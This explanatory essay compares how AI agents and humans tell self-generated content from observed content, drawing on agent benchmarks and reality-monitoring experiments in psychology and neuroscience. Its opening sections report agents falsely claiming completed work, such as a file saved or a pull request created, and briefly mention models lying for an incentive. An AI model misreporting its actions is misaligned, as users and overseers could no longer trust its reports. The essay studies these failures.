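# Telling self-generated content from observed content in AI agents

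## What does it mean to confuse generated content with observed content?

In psychology, source monitoring means judging where remembered or present content came from, such as whether a person saw an accident or only heard a friend describe it. One part of source monitoring, reality monitoring, separates self-generated content from observed content. Self-generated content is anything an agent produced itself, such as an imagined scene, a prediction, a plan or a sentence it wrote. Observed content reached the agent from outside, as a sensor reading, a user's message or the output of a command. People make this judgement constantly and mostly get it right. AI agents, which are programs that work towards a goal over many steps by acting and reading the results, have to make it too.

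Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise a long transcript. The agent writes a plan to read the transcript, draft the summary and save it as summary.md. It completes the first two steps but never issues the command to save the file, then tells the developer that the summary is now in summary.md. The agent based this claim only on its own plan, because it never received a folder listing or a confirmation that the file had been saved.

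Agents make errors like this in ordinary use. The error taxonomy in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, includes a nearly identical error, in which an agent claims that "the file was created" when it wasn't. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when users delegate work to agents, 679 user reports (10.3 per cent) described an agent misstating which actions it had performed.

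Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined whether false reports come from the agent's plan. In 5,851 sessions of developers working with coding agents, they compared the stated plan, the log of executed actions and the final report. In one session the agent reported "Created PR #117" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), but the log held only commands that inspected an automated test run and read files. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, reports were not in general closer to either the plan or the log. But the further execution had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of that correlation follows from how the researchers defined their scores. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log,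 so the report cannot score as closer to the plan. However, the definitions do not force any report to be closer to an abandoned plan than to the log, and many were.

The same confusion can affect what an agent does. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, one agent had to cut a product's price by 10 per cent. It typed in the correct price but failed to save it, then kept reducing the price until step 30. The agent seems to have mistaken the figure it had typed for the shop's price.

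### Perceived, predicted, imagined and remembered states

Here, a state is an agent's internal representation of a situation. What the agent may conclude from a state depends on how the agent formed it.

A perceived state is based on a current observation. If the agent lists the folder and sees summary.md, it may conclude that the file exists and act on that. A predicted state is one the agent expects to observe but has not yet observed. After issuing the write command, the agent can expect the next listing to show the file, but that expectation adds no evidence that the file is on the disk. The next listing tests the prediction. If the file is missing, either the command failed or the agent misunderstands the system.

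An imagined state is one the agent simulates without claiming that it holds now. For example, the agent might consider what would happen if it tried to save a file in a folder where it has no write permission, and conclude that the command would fail. That conclusion is conditional, so it may be correct and useful even if the agent never runs the command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) likewise distinguishes imagining something from perceiving or believing it, which require taking it to be the case, and from anticipating it, which requires expecting it.

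The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler uses "quarantining" for the way people keep imagined events from having effects outside the imagined episode. Children at a pretend tea party who tip over one of the empty cups then treat only that cup as empty, but they don't expect the table to be wet. Quarantining can be incomplete. Someone who has just imagined a monster in the closet may hesitate before opening the door, even without believing that anything is in there.

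An agent treats a remembered state as a situation it has met before. If it remembers seeing summary.md in a directory listing ten minutes ago, it can conclude that the file existed then and probably still does, unless something has deleted it. These conclusions depend on the memory having come from a listing. If a stored line reads "summary.md saved", the agent can't conclude anything about the disk until it knows whether the line records a result or an intention.

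A single human memory can have two sources. In *Defining imagination*, Vieten, Eitzen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who recalls a doctor's waiting room and is confident that magazines lay on the side table, when in fact the table was empty. Memory filled in a typical detail without the person noticing. The room is observed content and the magazines are self-generated, so any one label for the whole memory would be partly wrong.

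### Factual error, lying and failing to recognise one's own style

Confusing generated with observed content is an error about where something came from, and it can occur with or without an error about the world. If an automatic backup had happened to write summary.md, the agent's report would have been true, but the agent would have been just as confused about its source. An agent that faithfully reports an out-of-date folder listing is wrong about the file without being confused in this way. Many of the falsehoods that language models produce also don't involve this confusion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from plausible but false answers to factual questions, such as the date of a named person's birthday.

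An agent that mistakes its plan for a result is closer to confabulating than to lying. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar tells another person something they believe to be false and intends that person to believe it. Neurologists and psychologists use "confabulation" for producing a false memory or explanation that one takes to be true, with no intent to deceive. Models can also state falsehoods for a purpose. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) treats it as lying when a model knows the true answer but gives a false one because it has an incentive to, for example when it plays a salesperson who must sell at any cost.

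A lie and a confabulation can consist of the same words. An observer can tell from the log that an agent never saved the file it claims to have saved, but not what the agent had represented when it wrote its message. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question by defining the failure as a mismatch between the final report and the execution, without making any claim about intent. This definition also covers an agent that could not open a required file, guessed the answer and did not disclose the guess, so counts of false reports are a poor measure of source confusion. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed customer-service tasks and found that agents had claimed success in 45 per cent of the airline cases and 47 per cent of the retail ones. The share of those agents that had mistaken an intention for a result is unknown.

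In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) showed language models two responses to the same request and asked which one was theirs. The models tended to choose the text they judged better. How often a model picked its own text as "mine" closely tracked how often it picked it as "better" (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of text), and recognition fell below chance when the other text came from a stronger model. The task therefore largely tests judgements of style and quality, which are different from memory of a recent event. A person can know whether they posted a letter this morning even if they wouldn't recognise a page they wrote ten years ago. Similarly, the agent with the unsaved file needs to know whether the content in its current episode came back from the disk or was something it wrote itself.

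### Why simulation looks like perception

Imagining is too useful for people or agents to avoid the confusion simply by doing less of it. It lets them work out what would happen in a hypothetical situation, but it works well only when it draws on what they have learnt from perception. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026), an analysis by two neuroscientists and a philosopher, starts from this point. Before buying a couch, a person can picture turning it in the doorway to see whether it will fit. This helps because the brain has years of experience of how objects move and look when someone turns them. Running the simulation in the perceptual system makes use of that experience, and brain imaging and recordings from single neurons indicate that human brains do this. As a result, activity in that system can mean either that a couch is in the doorway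 or that the person is imagining one.

The brain could remove the ambiguity by copying its sensorimotor knowledge into a separate imagination system and simulating there. To simulate accurately, the copy would need every learnt connection of the original, but the brain would use it only to consider things that aren't happening. Dijkstra and colleagues regard this as possible in theory and very wasteful. The brain would also have to keep updating the copy as perceptual learning continued, or the copy would become outdated.

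Temporarily copying only the representations that one simulation needs would seem to take fewer resources, but a representation does nothing on its own. A photograph of a video game's screen records the state of play but not the rules that determine what can happen next. Similarly, an image of a couch, cut off from the learnt connections, cannot be used to predict what happens in the doorway.

So the brain reuses the original system, and something has to distinguish imagining from perceiving. Perhaps imagination uses only part of the system, such as a rough spatial layout without colour or texture, so that fine sensory detail is a sign of reality. But imagination would then lack detail that is sometimes needed. After food poisoning, for example, it helps to avoid whatever tastes or looks like the food that caused it, and working that out takes a fine-grained simulation. People also imagine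 detail that the task doesn't call for, like the couch's colour. Detail is therefore graded evidence of reality. In experiments, the more vividly people report imagining an object, the more likely they are to mistake it for something they perceive.

Imagination might instead carry an added signature. The leading candidate is top-down control, the deliberate direction that goes into producing an image. Monitoring this control takes little extra processing if the signal is already there, but it is unreliable. Some images come to mind unbidden and lack the signature, and paying attention to a real object involves the same sort of control.

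The remaining option is a flexible judgement that weighs richness of detail, degree of control and other cues according to the task. In one simple form, a sensory state counts as real if its signal strength exceeds a "reality threshold". This judgement can handle a vivid daydream or a faint sound. But it needs its own mechanism, which Dijkstra and colleagues tentatively place in the prefrontal cortex, and it will be wrong whenever the cues are misleading.

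The paper is a functional analysis and reports no new data. Its case against the duplicate rests on economy, which is a good argument about brains but a weaker one about software, since an engineer can copy a neural network in seconds. An engineer can also give every simulated state a provenance tag, a label that states where content came from, and this would provide the dependable signature that brains seem to lack. But a simulation is useful only if its result reaches whatever part of the agent decides and remembers, and the tag has to stay attached to the result until it gets there. The agent in the opening case had written its plan as a plan, but that distinction was lost somewhere between the plan and the closing message.

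### Agents with world models and agents built on language models

An agent with a world model reproduces the brain's arrangement fairly directly. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. An encoder, e, turns an observation o, such as a camera image, into a state s = e(o), which is a list of numbers. A transition function, f, takes a state and an action a and returns the expected next state, s′ = f(s, a). The agent can feed s′ back into f with another action and repeat this for any number of steps without a new observation. This sequence of states and actions is called a rollout. To plan, the agent generates rollouts for several courses of action and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

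The output of f must have the same format as the output of e, because f takes its own results as input and the part of the agent that chooses actions must work with both. Training also pushes f to output what e would produce from the real next observation, so the better the world model, the harder it is to tell a generated state from an encoded one by the numbers alone. Many designs also feed the previous state into the encoder, so even a perceived state contains some prediction. The same numbers in s′ can represent a predicted state if the agent has taken action a, or an imagined one if it is only considering a, and only the surrounding program records which.

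A language-model agent works with text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model combines the instructions and the user's request into a prompt, and software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. Sampling picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats. If the generated text contains a tool call, such as a command to list a folder, the surrounding program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". As Bolin describes the loop, this message ends the turn whether or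 not the file exists.

The context is everything the model can read at a given moment, up to a maximum length called the context window. It holds instructions, tool results, plans, reasoning and the model's earlier messages in one stream, separated by role markers, which are special tokens that label a stretch as system, user, tool or the model's own text. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Activations depend only on the sequence of tokens, so the model computes the same ones for a sentence it sampled itself as for an identical sentence that somebody pasted into the same place. The model can tell the two apart only by the role markers or by how well the words fit what it would have written.

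Some language-model agents write out the imagined outcome of an action before choosing it, in the same stream as their observations. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if these imagined outcomes are too optimistic and the agent believes them, it may attempt an action when the conditions for it aren't met. Long sessions can also lead to confusion. When a conversation gets close to the limit of the context window, Codex replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote a summary that became the new input, so anything it had read from disk was preserved only in the model's own words.

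## How do people tell a memory of imagining from a memory of seeing?

A person's memory, like a language model's context, contains both observed and self-generated content. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that human memories have no label for their source, and that people infer the source when they remember.

Their model starts from how the two kinds of memory differ on average. Perceiving an event leaves more sensory detail, such as colour and sound, and more context, such as where and when it happened. Imagining an event takes more mental work, such as searching for an idea or constructing an image, and leaves more traces of that work, which psychologists call "cognitive operations". In one example from *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring*, by Simons, Garrison and Johnson, someone trusts a memory because they remember what the dentist's office looked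 like. In another, someone concludes that an idea was their own because they remember having a specific reason for it.

A person might compare the memory with similar ones whose source they know, or weigh its features against each other, according to Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*. A simple way to write the weighing is

e = w₁ × sensory detail + w₂ × context − w₃ × cognitive operations

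where the w's are weights. The person judges that the event happened if e is above some criterion, c. The two kinds of memory overlap, so any criterion produces mistakes. A vivid daydream may score above c, especially if it came without effort, and a dull event that the person barely noticed may score below it.

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the account to sources of every kind. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, for example, may infer that they heard it on the radio. In this account, people usually make a quick, heuristic judgement from the qualities of the memory, but sometimes they also reason about it using other things they know. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party. Judged quickly, the memory seems real, but the person then recalls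 that Frank was out of town that day. People are more likely to make this slower check when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### How imagining changes what people remember

In *Fact and fantasy*, Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977) tested whether bringing a word to mind raises people's estimates of how often they saw it. Students worked through booklets containing 36 common words, each paired with a cue such as the name of its category. They saw each word 2, 5 or 8 times. On other pages they saw only the cue and had to write the word from memory, again 2, 5 or 8 times. Nobody told them they would have to count. Afterwards, 20 students estimated how often they had seen each word, and another 20 estimated how often they had to recall it.

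The students' estimates of how often they had seen a word rose with the number of times they had seen it, but also with the number of times they had recalled it. The reported statistics imply that recalling accounted for more of the variation in these estimates than seeing did. That comparison is a little unfair, because students had three seconds for each recall and two for each viewing, and only recall required a response. Recalling a word had a larger effect on estimates of recalling than on estimates of seeing, so the students weren't just using a single tally of how often they had met each word, which would have produced equal effects.

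Students who write down a word also see it, so in a second experiment some students only thought of the word and ticked a box if they could remember it. This silent recall also raised the estimates, but by less than written recall did.

Later experiments used pictures. In a 1979 experiment, children aged 8 to 12 and college students saw pictures of familiar objects one, two or three times and imagined them zero, one or three times. In every age group, imagining a picture raised participants' estimates of how often it had appeared, and the effect was somewhat larger in the adults than in the children. *Dissociativity, imagery vividness, and reality monitoring* reports the same kind of confusion in 220 people who saw and imagined common objects.

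People also make such errors when nobody has asked them to imagine anything. Stephan-Otto, Siddi and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures*, had 26 adults sort 90 items into vegetables and other things. Half the items appeared as a word with a picture and half as a word alone. In a surprise test about six minutes later, the participants said which items had come with a picture. On average, they reported a picture for 25.4 of the 45 items that had one and for 9.5 of the 45 that did not. Some of those false reports were probably guesses.

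The equivalent error for actions is called imagination inflation. In an experiment that Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger published in 1998, people heard simple instructions, such as to break a toothpick, and carried out only some of them. In a later session, they imagined performing actions up to five times each. The more often they imagined an action, the more likely they were to claim they had performed it in the first session. In everyday life, a person may be unsure whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. The coding agent that reported saving summary.md, when it had only planned to, made a similar mistake.

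### Testing the cues

If people infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as sensory detail, then changing those qualities should change their mistakes. In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded people tasted four fruits and imagined tasting four others, concentrating on either a few or many of each fruit's sensory qualities. A week later, those who had concentrated on a few qualities could tell the imagined fruits from the tasted ones, while those who had concentrated on many tended to remember imagined fruits as tasted. People are also more likely to think they heard a word they only imagined if they imagined it in the speaker's voice instead of their own.

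Reducing the mental work has a similar effect. In another experiment, people looked at halves of symmetrical shapes and imagined the whole. The missing half is easy to imagine when the left and right sides mirror each other, and people later had trouble remembering which of these shapes they had seen whole. Imagining the missing half did not add to the confusion when the top and bottom mirrored each other.

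Garrison and colleagues tested both cues with a word-pair task, and researchers have since given a version of it to language models. The 45 participants saw or heard familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". In some trials the second word was missing and they had to supply it. They then said the whole pair, aloud or silently. In the test, they got the first word and had to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or never met the pair in the experiment.

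Because silent speech is more like heard speech than like print, the researchers expected people to have more trouble identifying the source of imagined words when the pairs were spoken than when they were printed. They did, and the effect was large (1.1 standard deviations). For perceived words, the format made no reliable difference. Weak memories of the imagined words can't explain this. Among pairs that participants heard and then repeated aloud, for instance, they recognised 90.8 per cent of those they had completed themselves and 87.6 per cent of those they had heard in full.

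Speaking the words aloud also made people better at judging whether they had perceived or imagined them, even though they spoke both kinds. Garrison and colleagues suggest that planning to say a word one has just imagined takes more mental work than repeating a perceived one. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested.

People in this task mostly erred by remembering imagined words as perceived. This bias is common in such experiments, and a belief about memory may contribute to it. When people falsely recognise a new item, they tend to credit it to someone else, which Johnson and her co-workers called the "it had to be you" effect. Because the item is new, they have no memory of its source and must be relying on a rule. They seem to assume that they would remember coming up with the item themselves, so when they don't, they conclude that it came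 from outside.

The slower check can correct some errors. Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000), in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, found that people were especially likely to falsely remember seeing an event if they had both heard it and imagined seeing it. Hearing the event gave them a real memory that supported the imagined one. They made fewer errors when they considered where the memory might have come from or examined its features more carefully.

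### Separating source memory from guessing

People can also give the right source by luck. The usual scores therefore mix source memory with guessing and with the ability to recognise the item at all, a problem discussed in *Does sleep benefit source memory?*. William Batchelder and David Riefer published a model in 1990 that separates the three. It is a multinomial model, which means that it gives a probability for each possible answer. In an experiment with seen, imagined and new pictures, it uses these quantities:

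- D is the probability that a person recognises a picture from the study phase (item memory).
- d is the probability that they remember the source of a picture they recognise (source memory).
- a is the probability that they guess "seen" when they recognise a picture but don't remember its source.
- b is the probability that they guess that an unrecognised picture is old.
- g is the probability that they then guess "seen".

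A person can correctly answer "seen" by remembering the source, by recognising the picture and guessing the source, or by guessing everything:

P("seen" if seen) = D × d + D × (1 − d) × a + (1 − D) × b × g

For an imagined picture, only the two kinds of guess lead to the answer "seen":

P("seen" if imagined) = D × (1 − d) × a + (1 − D) × b × g

If D and d are the same for both kinds of picture, subtracting the second equation from the first removes the guesses and leaves D × d.

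Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each look at 100 pictures and imagine 100 others. The test includes those 200 pictures and 100 new ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Pictures | Ana: "seen" / "imagined" / "new" | Ben: "seen" / "imagined" / "new" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seen | 63 / 21 / 16 | 63 / 21 / 16 |
| 100 imagined | 63 / 21 / 16 | 21 / 63 / 16 |
| 100 new | 15 / 5 / 80 | 10 / 10 / 80 |

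Ben remembers some sources and Ana remembers none, but scoring only the seen pictures would miss this difference, because both people call 84 of them old and give the right source for 63 of those, or 75 per cent. Ana answers "seen" just as often for imagined pictures, so D × d = 0.63 − 0.63 = 0, and she is guessing "seen" three times out of four. For Ben, D × d = 0.63 − 0.21 = 0.42. He calls 20 per cent of the new pictures old, so b = 0.2. He calls 84 per cent of the studied pictures old, and 0.84 = D + (1 − D) × 0.2 gives D = 0.8. His source memory, d, is therefore 0.42 / 0.8, or about 0.53.

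Researchers often average the scores for the two sources instead. This works for Ana, whose 75 and 25 per cent average to 50, which is chance. But suppose that Cem, also invented, recognises 90 of the 100 imagined pictures and 50 of the 100 seen ones, and remembers no sources. He answers "imagined" for every picture he recognises, then guesses that a fifth of the rest are old and answers "seen" for those. He gets the source right for 90 of the 92 imagined pictures he calls old, and for 10 of the 60 seen ones. His average is 57 per cent, which could be mistaken for a little source memory. His strategy is an extreme version of "it had to be you", and it raises his average above chance because he recognises imagined pictures more often. Participants in the word-pair task also recognised imagined items more often, 89.8 per cent against 82.8.

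If D and d can differ between seen and imagined pictures, the model has seven unknowns, but the answers supply only six independent proportions. The researcher therefore has to add an assumption, such as a equals g, and a wrong assumption can distort the estimate of source memory.

### Evidence from the brain

Damage to the frontal lobes often makes it very hard for people to remember where information came from, even when they still recognise the information. Simons and colleagues argue that the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, has a key role in reality monitoring. In brain scans, activity in the part of this region nearest the midline differs depending on whether people are remembering something they generated or something they perceived. The difference appears for words, faces and objects, whether the self-generated items are harder or easier to remember. People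 with less activity there were also more likely to say they had seen items they had only imagined.

The evidence is weaker when researchers search the whole brain. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, a meta-analysis, found activity in this region with a lenient statistical threshold but not with a strict one that corrects for the number of places tested. It excluded studies that examined only a region chosen in advance, which provide much of the support for this region's role.

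Scans also can't show that the region is needed for the judgement. Researchers have tested this by changing brain activity, and *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) enhances internal source monitoring abilities* describes some of their conflicting results. One team passed a weak current through the left superior temporal gyrus, an area involved in hearing, and found that people more often remembered imagined words as heard. Another team used half the current, placed the electrodes differently, and found no effect. They suggested that prefrontal activity accompanies the judgement but isn't necessary for it.

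The paracingulate sulcus, a fold in the medial prefrontal cortex, is prominent in about half of people. Buda, Fornito and colleagues studied healthy adults with and without it in *A specific brain structural basis for individual differences in reality monitoring* (2011). Participants had to remember whether they had seen or imagined the second word of a pair, and whether they or the experimenter had read the pair aloud (Medical Xpress, *Keeping track of reality*, 2011). Those who lacked the fold on both sides of the brain did worse on both tasks.

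The fold may also be related to hallucinations. Garrison, Fernyhough and colleagues (2015), in *Paracingulate sulcus morphology is associated with hallucinations in the human brain*, compared 79 patients with schizophrenia who had hallucinated with 34 who never had. The fold's combined length on both sides of the brain was on average 19.2 millimetres shorter in those who had. A statistical model using its length on the left side correctly classified 70.8 per cent of the patients. But guessing that every patient had hallucinated would have been right for 79 of the 113, or 69.9 per cent, so the fold's length barely helps predict whether a particular patient hallucinates. The difference between the groups may still help explain the cause of hallucinations, but the researchers compared scans with histories of hallucination, so the link to reality monitoring is indirect.

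It is also unclear how the fold would affect the judgement. People with less of it tend to have more grey matter around it. Simons and colleagues suggest that the extra grey matter could reflect weaker connections with the regions that process sensory detail. They leave open why poor reality monitoring goes with both more grey matter and less activity in this area.

### Does memory store a source label?

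Johnson and Raye's model would be wrong if people stored a source label with each memory and read it back. Some information about source does enter memory at the time of the event. In *The effect of object processing in content-dependent source memory*, people studied items in different colours during a brain scan. Activity in several areas, including the left hippocampus, was greater for items whose colour they later remembered than for items they recognised but matched with the wrong colour. *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children’s source monitoring* (2017) reports that children are better at source monitoring if they connect an event with its source when it happens. People can also remember a source without the item. Ball et al. (2014) give the example of someone who can't recall what they drank at the weekend but knows they drank it in a restaurant.

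These findings rule out the idea that people make up the source entirely at the time of remembering, but they are compatible with Johnson and Raye's model, in which people infer the source from details such as a colour or a place. If memories instead carried a label that marked an event as seen or imagined regardless of its details, concentrating on more of an imagined fruit's qualities shouldn't make people think they had tasted it.

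Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it resembled one they had seen. The more such objects they had seen, the more errors they made. A label on the memory of the imagined object should not depend on what else the person has seen, so these errors are easier to explain if details from similar memories influence the judgement.

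Labels might also let people search memory by source, as they would search an inbox by sender. Halamish et al. (2012), in *Source constrained recall*, argue that people can control what comes to mind as well as check it afterwards. They can do this by repeating, during recall, the kind of thinking they did when learning the material, which doesn't require a label. Attempts to show a similar effect in recognition have been less successful. In one series, the first experiment found it but the next three did not.

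None of this rules out a label that people store only sometimes, or often lose or ignore. The multinomial model assumes that people either remember the source or guess. It also can't show whether they use such a label, because d would be the same whether they read a label or recalled a decisive detail.

Inferring a memory's source from its details fails if imagined and seen events leave the same details, whereas a reliable label would still work. In *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, Gershman (2019) compares reality monitoring to a type of machine learning in which one network generates imitations of real data and another, the discriminator, tries to detect them. If the imitations match the real data perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than chance. Gershman presents the application to the brain as speculative, but the mathematical point applies to any judgement based only on content.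 People can tell themselves at the time that they are only imagining something, but they must also remember that thought, and they may later recall the image without it.

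## How do people tell imagining or expecting from seeing as it happens?

People can mistake something they are seeing for something they are imagining. In experiments that Mary Cheves West Perky published in 1910, people stared at a white dot on what looked like part of a wall but was a sheet of frosted glass, and tried to imagine a tomato. Once they reported an image, assistants hidden in the next room slowly brightened a tomato-shaped patch of red light on the back of the glass. The patch had soft edges and swayed slightly. The assistants then did the same for a book, a banana, an orange, a leaf and a lemon, each in a suitable colour. Burnett (2024), in *The Eye and the Mind*, reconstructs the procedure from Perky's paper.

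Perky had measured in advance how bright the patches had to be for people to see them. During the experiment the light rose clearly above that level, but nearly everyone thought they were imagining it. "I am imagining it all; it's all imagination," one person said. The few exceptions came when the assistants made a noise or let stray light through. The trick worked even on graduate students in experimental psychology, some of whom found the explanation hard to believe.

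The light still affected what people described. One person tried to imagine a maple leaf and was surprised to get an elm leaf. Another meant to imagine a banana lying flat, but it stood upright. People also added details of their own. One saw veins in the leaf and another could read the title of the book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*. Like the remembered waiting room with its imagined magazines, these experiences were partly observed and partly self-generated.

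Perky concluded that a clearly visible object can pass for an imagined one. Sydney Segal, who repeated the experiment in the 1960s, came to doubt this. Segal's first attempts failed because people noticed the patches, and the effect returned only when they were relaxed beforehand. Segal then projected a tomato while people imagined the New York skyline. Several didn't notice the tomato but reported imagining New York at sunset.

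Segal proposed that imagining makes people worse at seeing. Psychologists measure this with d′, which is how well someone distinguishes trials with a stimulus from trials without one, regardless of their tendency to say yes. Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, reports that imagining a picture lowered d′ from 2.74 to 1.70 in an experiment by Segal and Fusella. Distraction doesn't seem to be the main cause, because in later experiments the loss lasted for four or five seconds after people had cleared the image from their minds, and it disappeared if they imagined the picture behind the target instead of on top of it. Many psychologists now call this loss of sensitivity the "Perky effect". It can explain why someone misses a faint tomato, but not why the skyline they are imagining turns red.

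### Testing each person only once

Perky's participants didn't know that a real picture might appear. Anyone who finds out will start looking for it, so researchers can't run hundreds of trials per person, as they usually would. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, got round this by recruiting hundreds of people online and testing each person once.

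Participants looked at flickering visual noise and imagined a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) tilted to the left or right. They rated how vivid the image was from 1 to 5. For nine trials the screen showed only noise. On the tenth, without warning, a real grating gradually appeared until it was just detectable. For some participants it had the tilt they were imagining, and for others it was at right angles to it. After participants rated vividness as usual, the researchers asked whether there had been a grating on the screen or whether they had only imagined it. The analysis included 272 of the 400 people recruited. Most of the others had done badly on a later test of whether they could see such faint gratings.

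The researchers compared three models of how people make this judgement. Each model includes a signal from the screen, x, and a signal from imagination, i. The person answers "real" if the relevant quantity is above a threshold.

- **Separate sources.** The judgement depends on x alone and vividness on i alone. It shouldn't matter whether the grating matches the image.
- **Explaining away.** The brain attributes input to imagination if it fits what the person is trying to imagine, so the judgement depends on x − i. Matching imagery should make a real grating harder to notice, and people who answer "imagined" should report more vivid images. The brain discounts the sensory effects of its own movements in a similar way.
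- **Mixing.** The judgement and the vividness rating both depend on x + i. Matching imagery should make people more likely to answer "real", and those who do should report more vivid images.

When the grating matched the image participants were imagining, 41 per cent judged it real, compared with 25 per cent when it didn't match. In the matching group, those who answered "real" rated the vividness of their image at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who answered "imagined". Only the mixing model predicted both results.

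People who noticed the grating might have rated its vividness instead of that of the image they were imagining. To check, Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment in which they showed 339 people no grating. About 12 per cent still said there had been one, and they rated their imagined images as more vivid than the others did (2.80 against 2.29).

This supports the idea that a strong image can pass for a real grating, but it doesn't show what people were rating in the first experiment. There, the people in the matching group who correctly answered "real" had averaged 2.11 on the earlier trials, and their ratings rose by a full point when the grating appeared. In the second experiment, where no grating appeared, those who answered "real" had averaged 2.78 on the earlier trials and 2.80 on the last. The grating in the first experiment may have made people's images seem more vivid, as the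 mixing model predicts, but ratings would have risen just as much if people could tell the grating from their image and rated only the grating.

### Imagery plus input plus noise

The mixing model is a form of signal detection, a theory of how people decide whether a faint signal is present. In simplified form, the strength of the experience is

s = i + x + n

where n is random noise in the nervous system. The person judges the experience real if s is above the reality threshold, T. Each tilt has its own s, so imagining a left-tilted grating adds nothing to the signal for a right-tilted one.

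Suppose that T is 2.5 and that the noise has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With some other invented values, the chances of answering "real" are:

| Situation | i | x | Chance of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint grating, image of the other tilt | 0 | 1 | 7% |
| Ordinary image, no grating | 1.5 | 0 | 16% |
| Faint grating, matching image | 1.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Very vivid image, no grating | 3 | 0 | 69% |
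| Clearly visible grating, no image | 0 | 6 | over 99.9% |

In everyday life, most objects are like the case in the last row and most images are much weaker, so a single threshold works well. It fails when objects and images overlap in strength, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If T rises to 4, the person mistakes an ordinary image for something real less than 1 per cent of the time, but dismisses the faint grating with a matching image 93 per cent of the time.

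Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's participants might have mistaken pictures they could see for imagined ones because their threshold was high, since people in 1910 had little reason to suspect that someone was projecting a tomato onto the wall. They also allow that Perky's result may have been a false positive from a small sample.

Their own data suggest that context matters. After the critical trial, participants practised on 40 trials with real gratings, and the researchers then asked them again about the critical trial. In the experiment without a grating, 204 of the 339 people changed their answer, about 180 of them (89 per cent) from "imagined" to "real". Practice may have lowered their threshold by teaching them that faint gratings were common. But they were judging a memory, and some may have reasoned that they had probably missed a grating.

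The threshold also has to differ between people. Those who missed a matching grating had reported more vivid images on the earlier trials than those who noticed it (2.48 against 2.11). If everyone used the same threshold, the opposite would happen, because people with vivid imagery would need less input from the screen to cross it. People who are used to vivid images may require a stronger signal before they call something real. Even so, the people who were fooled when the screen was empty also tended to have vivid imagery.

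Reeves questions whether imagery simply adds to the signal. If it did, it would raise s equally with and without a grating, which would make people say "real" more often without changing d′. But Segal found that d′ fell while people's readiness to say yes hardly changed. Reeves argues that a matching image does strengthen the signal, but that any image also adds noise that grows with the signal's strength. Imagery should then help people detect very faint objects and hinder them with clearer ones. That could explain why Dijkstra and Fleming's results with faint gratings differ from Perky's with brighter patches. But Reeves's model is about how well people detect things, and doesn't explain why imagery shifts their readiness to say yes in only some experiments.

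### The brain's "reality signal"

In 2025 Dijkstra and colleagues published a brain-imaging study of the same judgement in *Neuron*. They scanned 26 people who were looking for faint diagonal lines while imagining lines of the same or the opposite tilt. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*, activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that responds to objects and faces, predicted whether people would call the lines real, both when they had seen the lines and when they had only imagined them.

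Activity in the anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain, rose along with activity in the fusiform gyrus. The researchers think that the fusiform gyrus adds up imagery and input, and that the anterior insula compares the total with a threshold. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes how participants also reported more vivid images when matching lines were on the screen, as expected if the brain mixes imagery with input. The team has not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more or less real, so the activity might accompany the judgement without causing it.

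But seen and imagined objects don't produce identical activity. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, discuss recordings from single neurons in people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In a part of the temporal lobe that processes objects, about 40 per cent of the neurons tuned to objects became active again when the patients imagined those objects. Yet a computer program could tell from a small number of neurons whether a patient was seeing or imagining an object. The program may have used only the strength of the activity, or it may have found another difference, which the brain might or might not use.

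If the brain has a better cue, people don't seem to use it when they judge how sure they are. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked 102 people, then another 111, to detect faint gratings while imagining the same grating, a perpendicular one or nothing. The participants knew that real gratings would appear. Imagining the same grating made them say "present" more often but didn't make them better at telling whether it was there.

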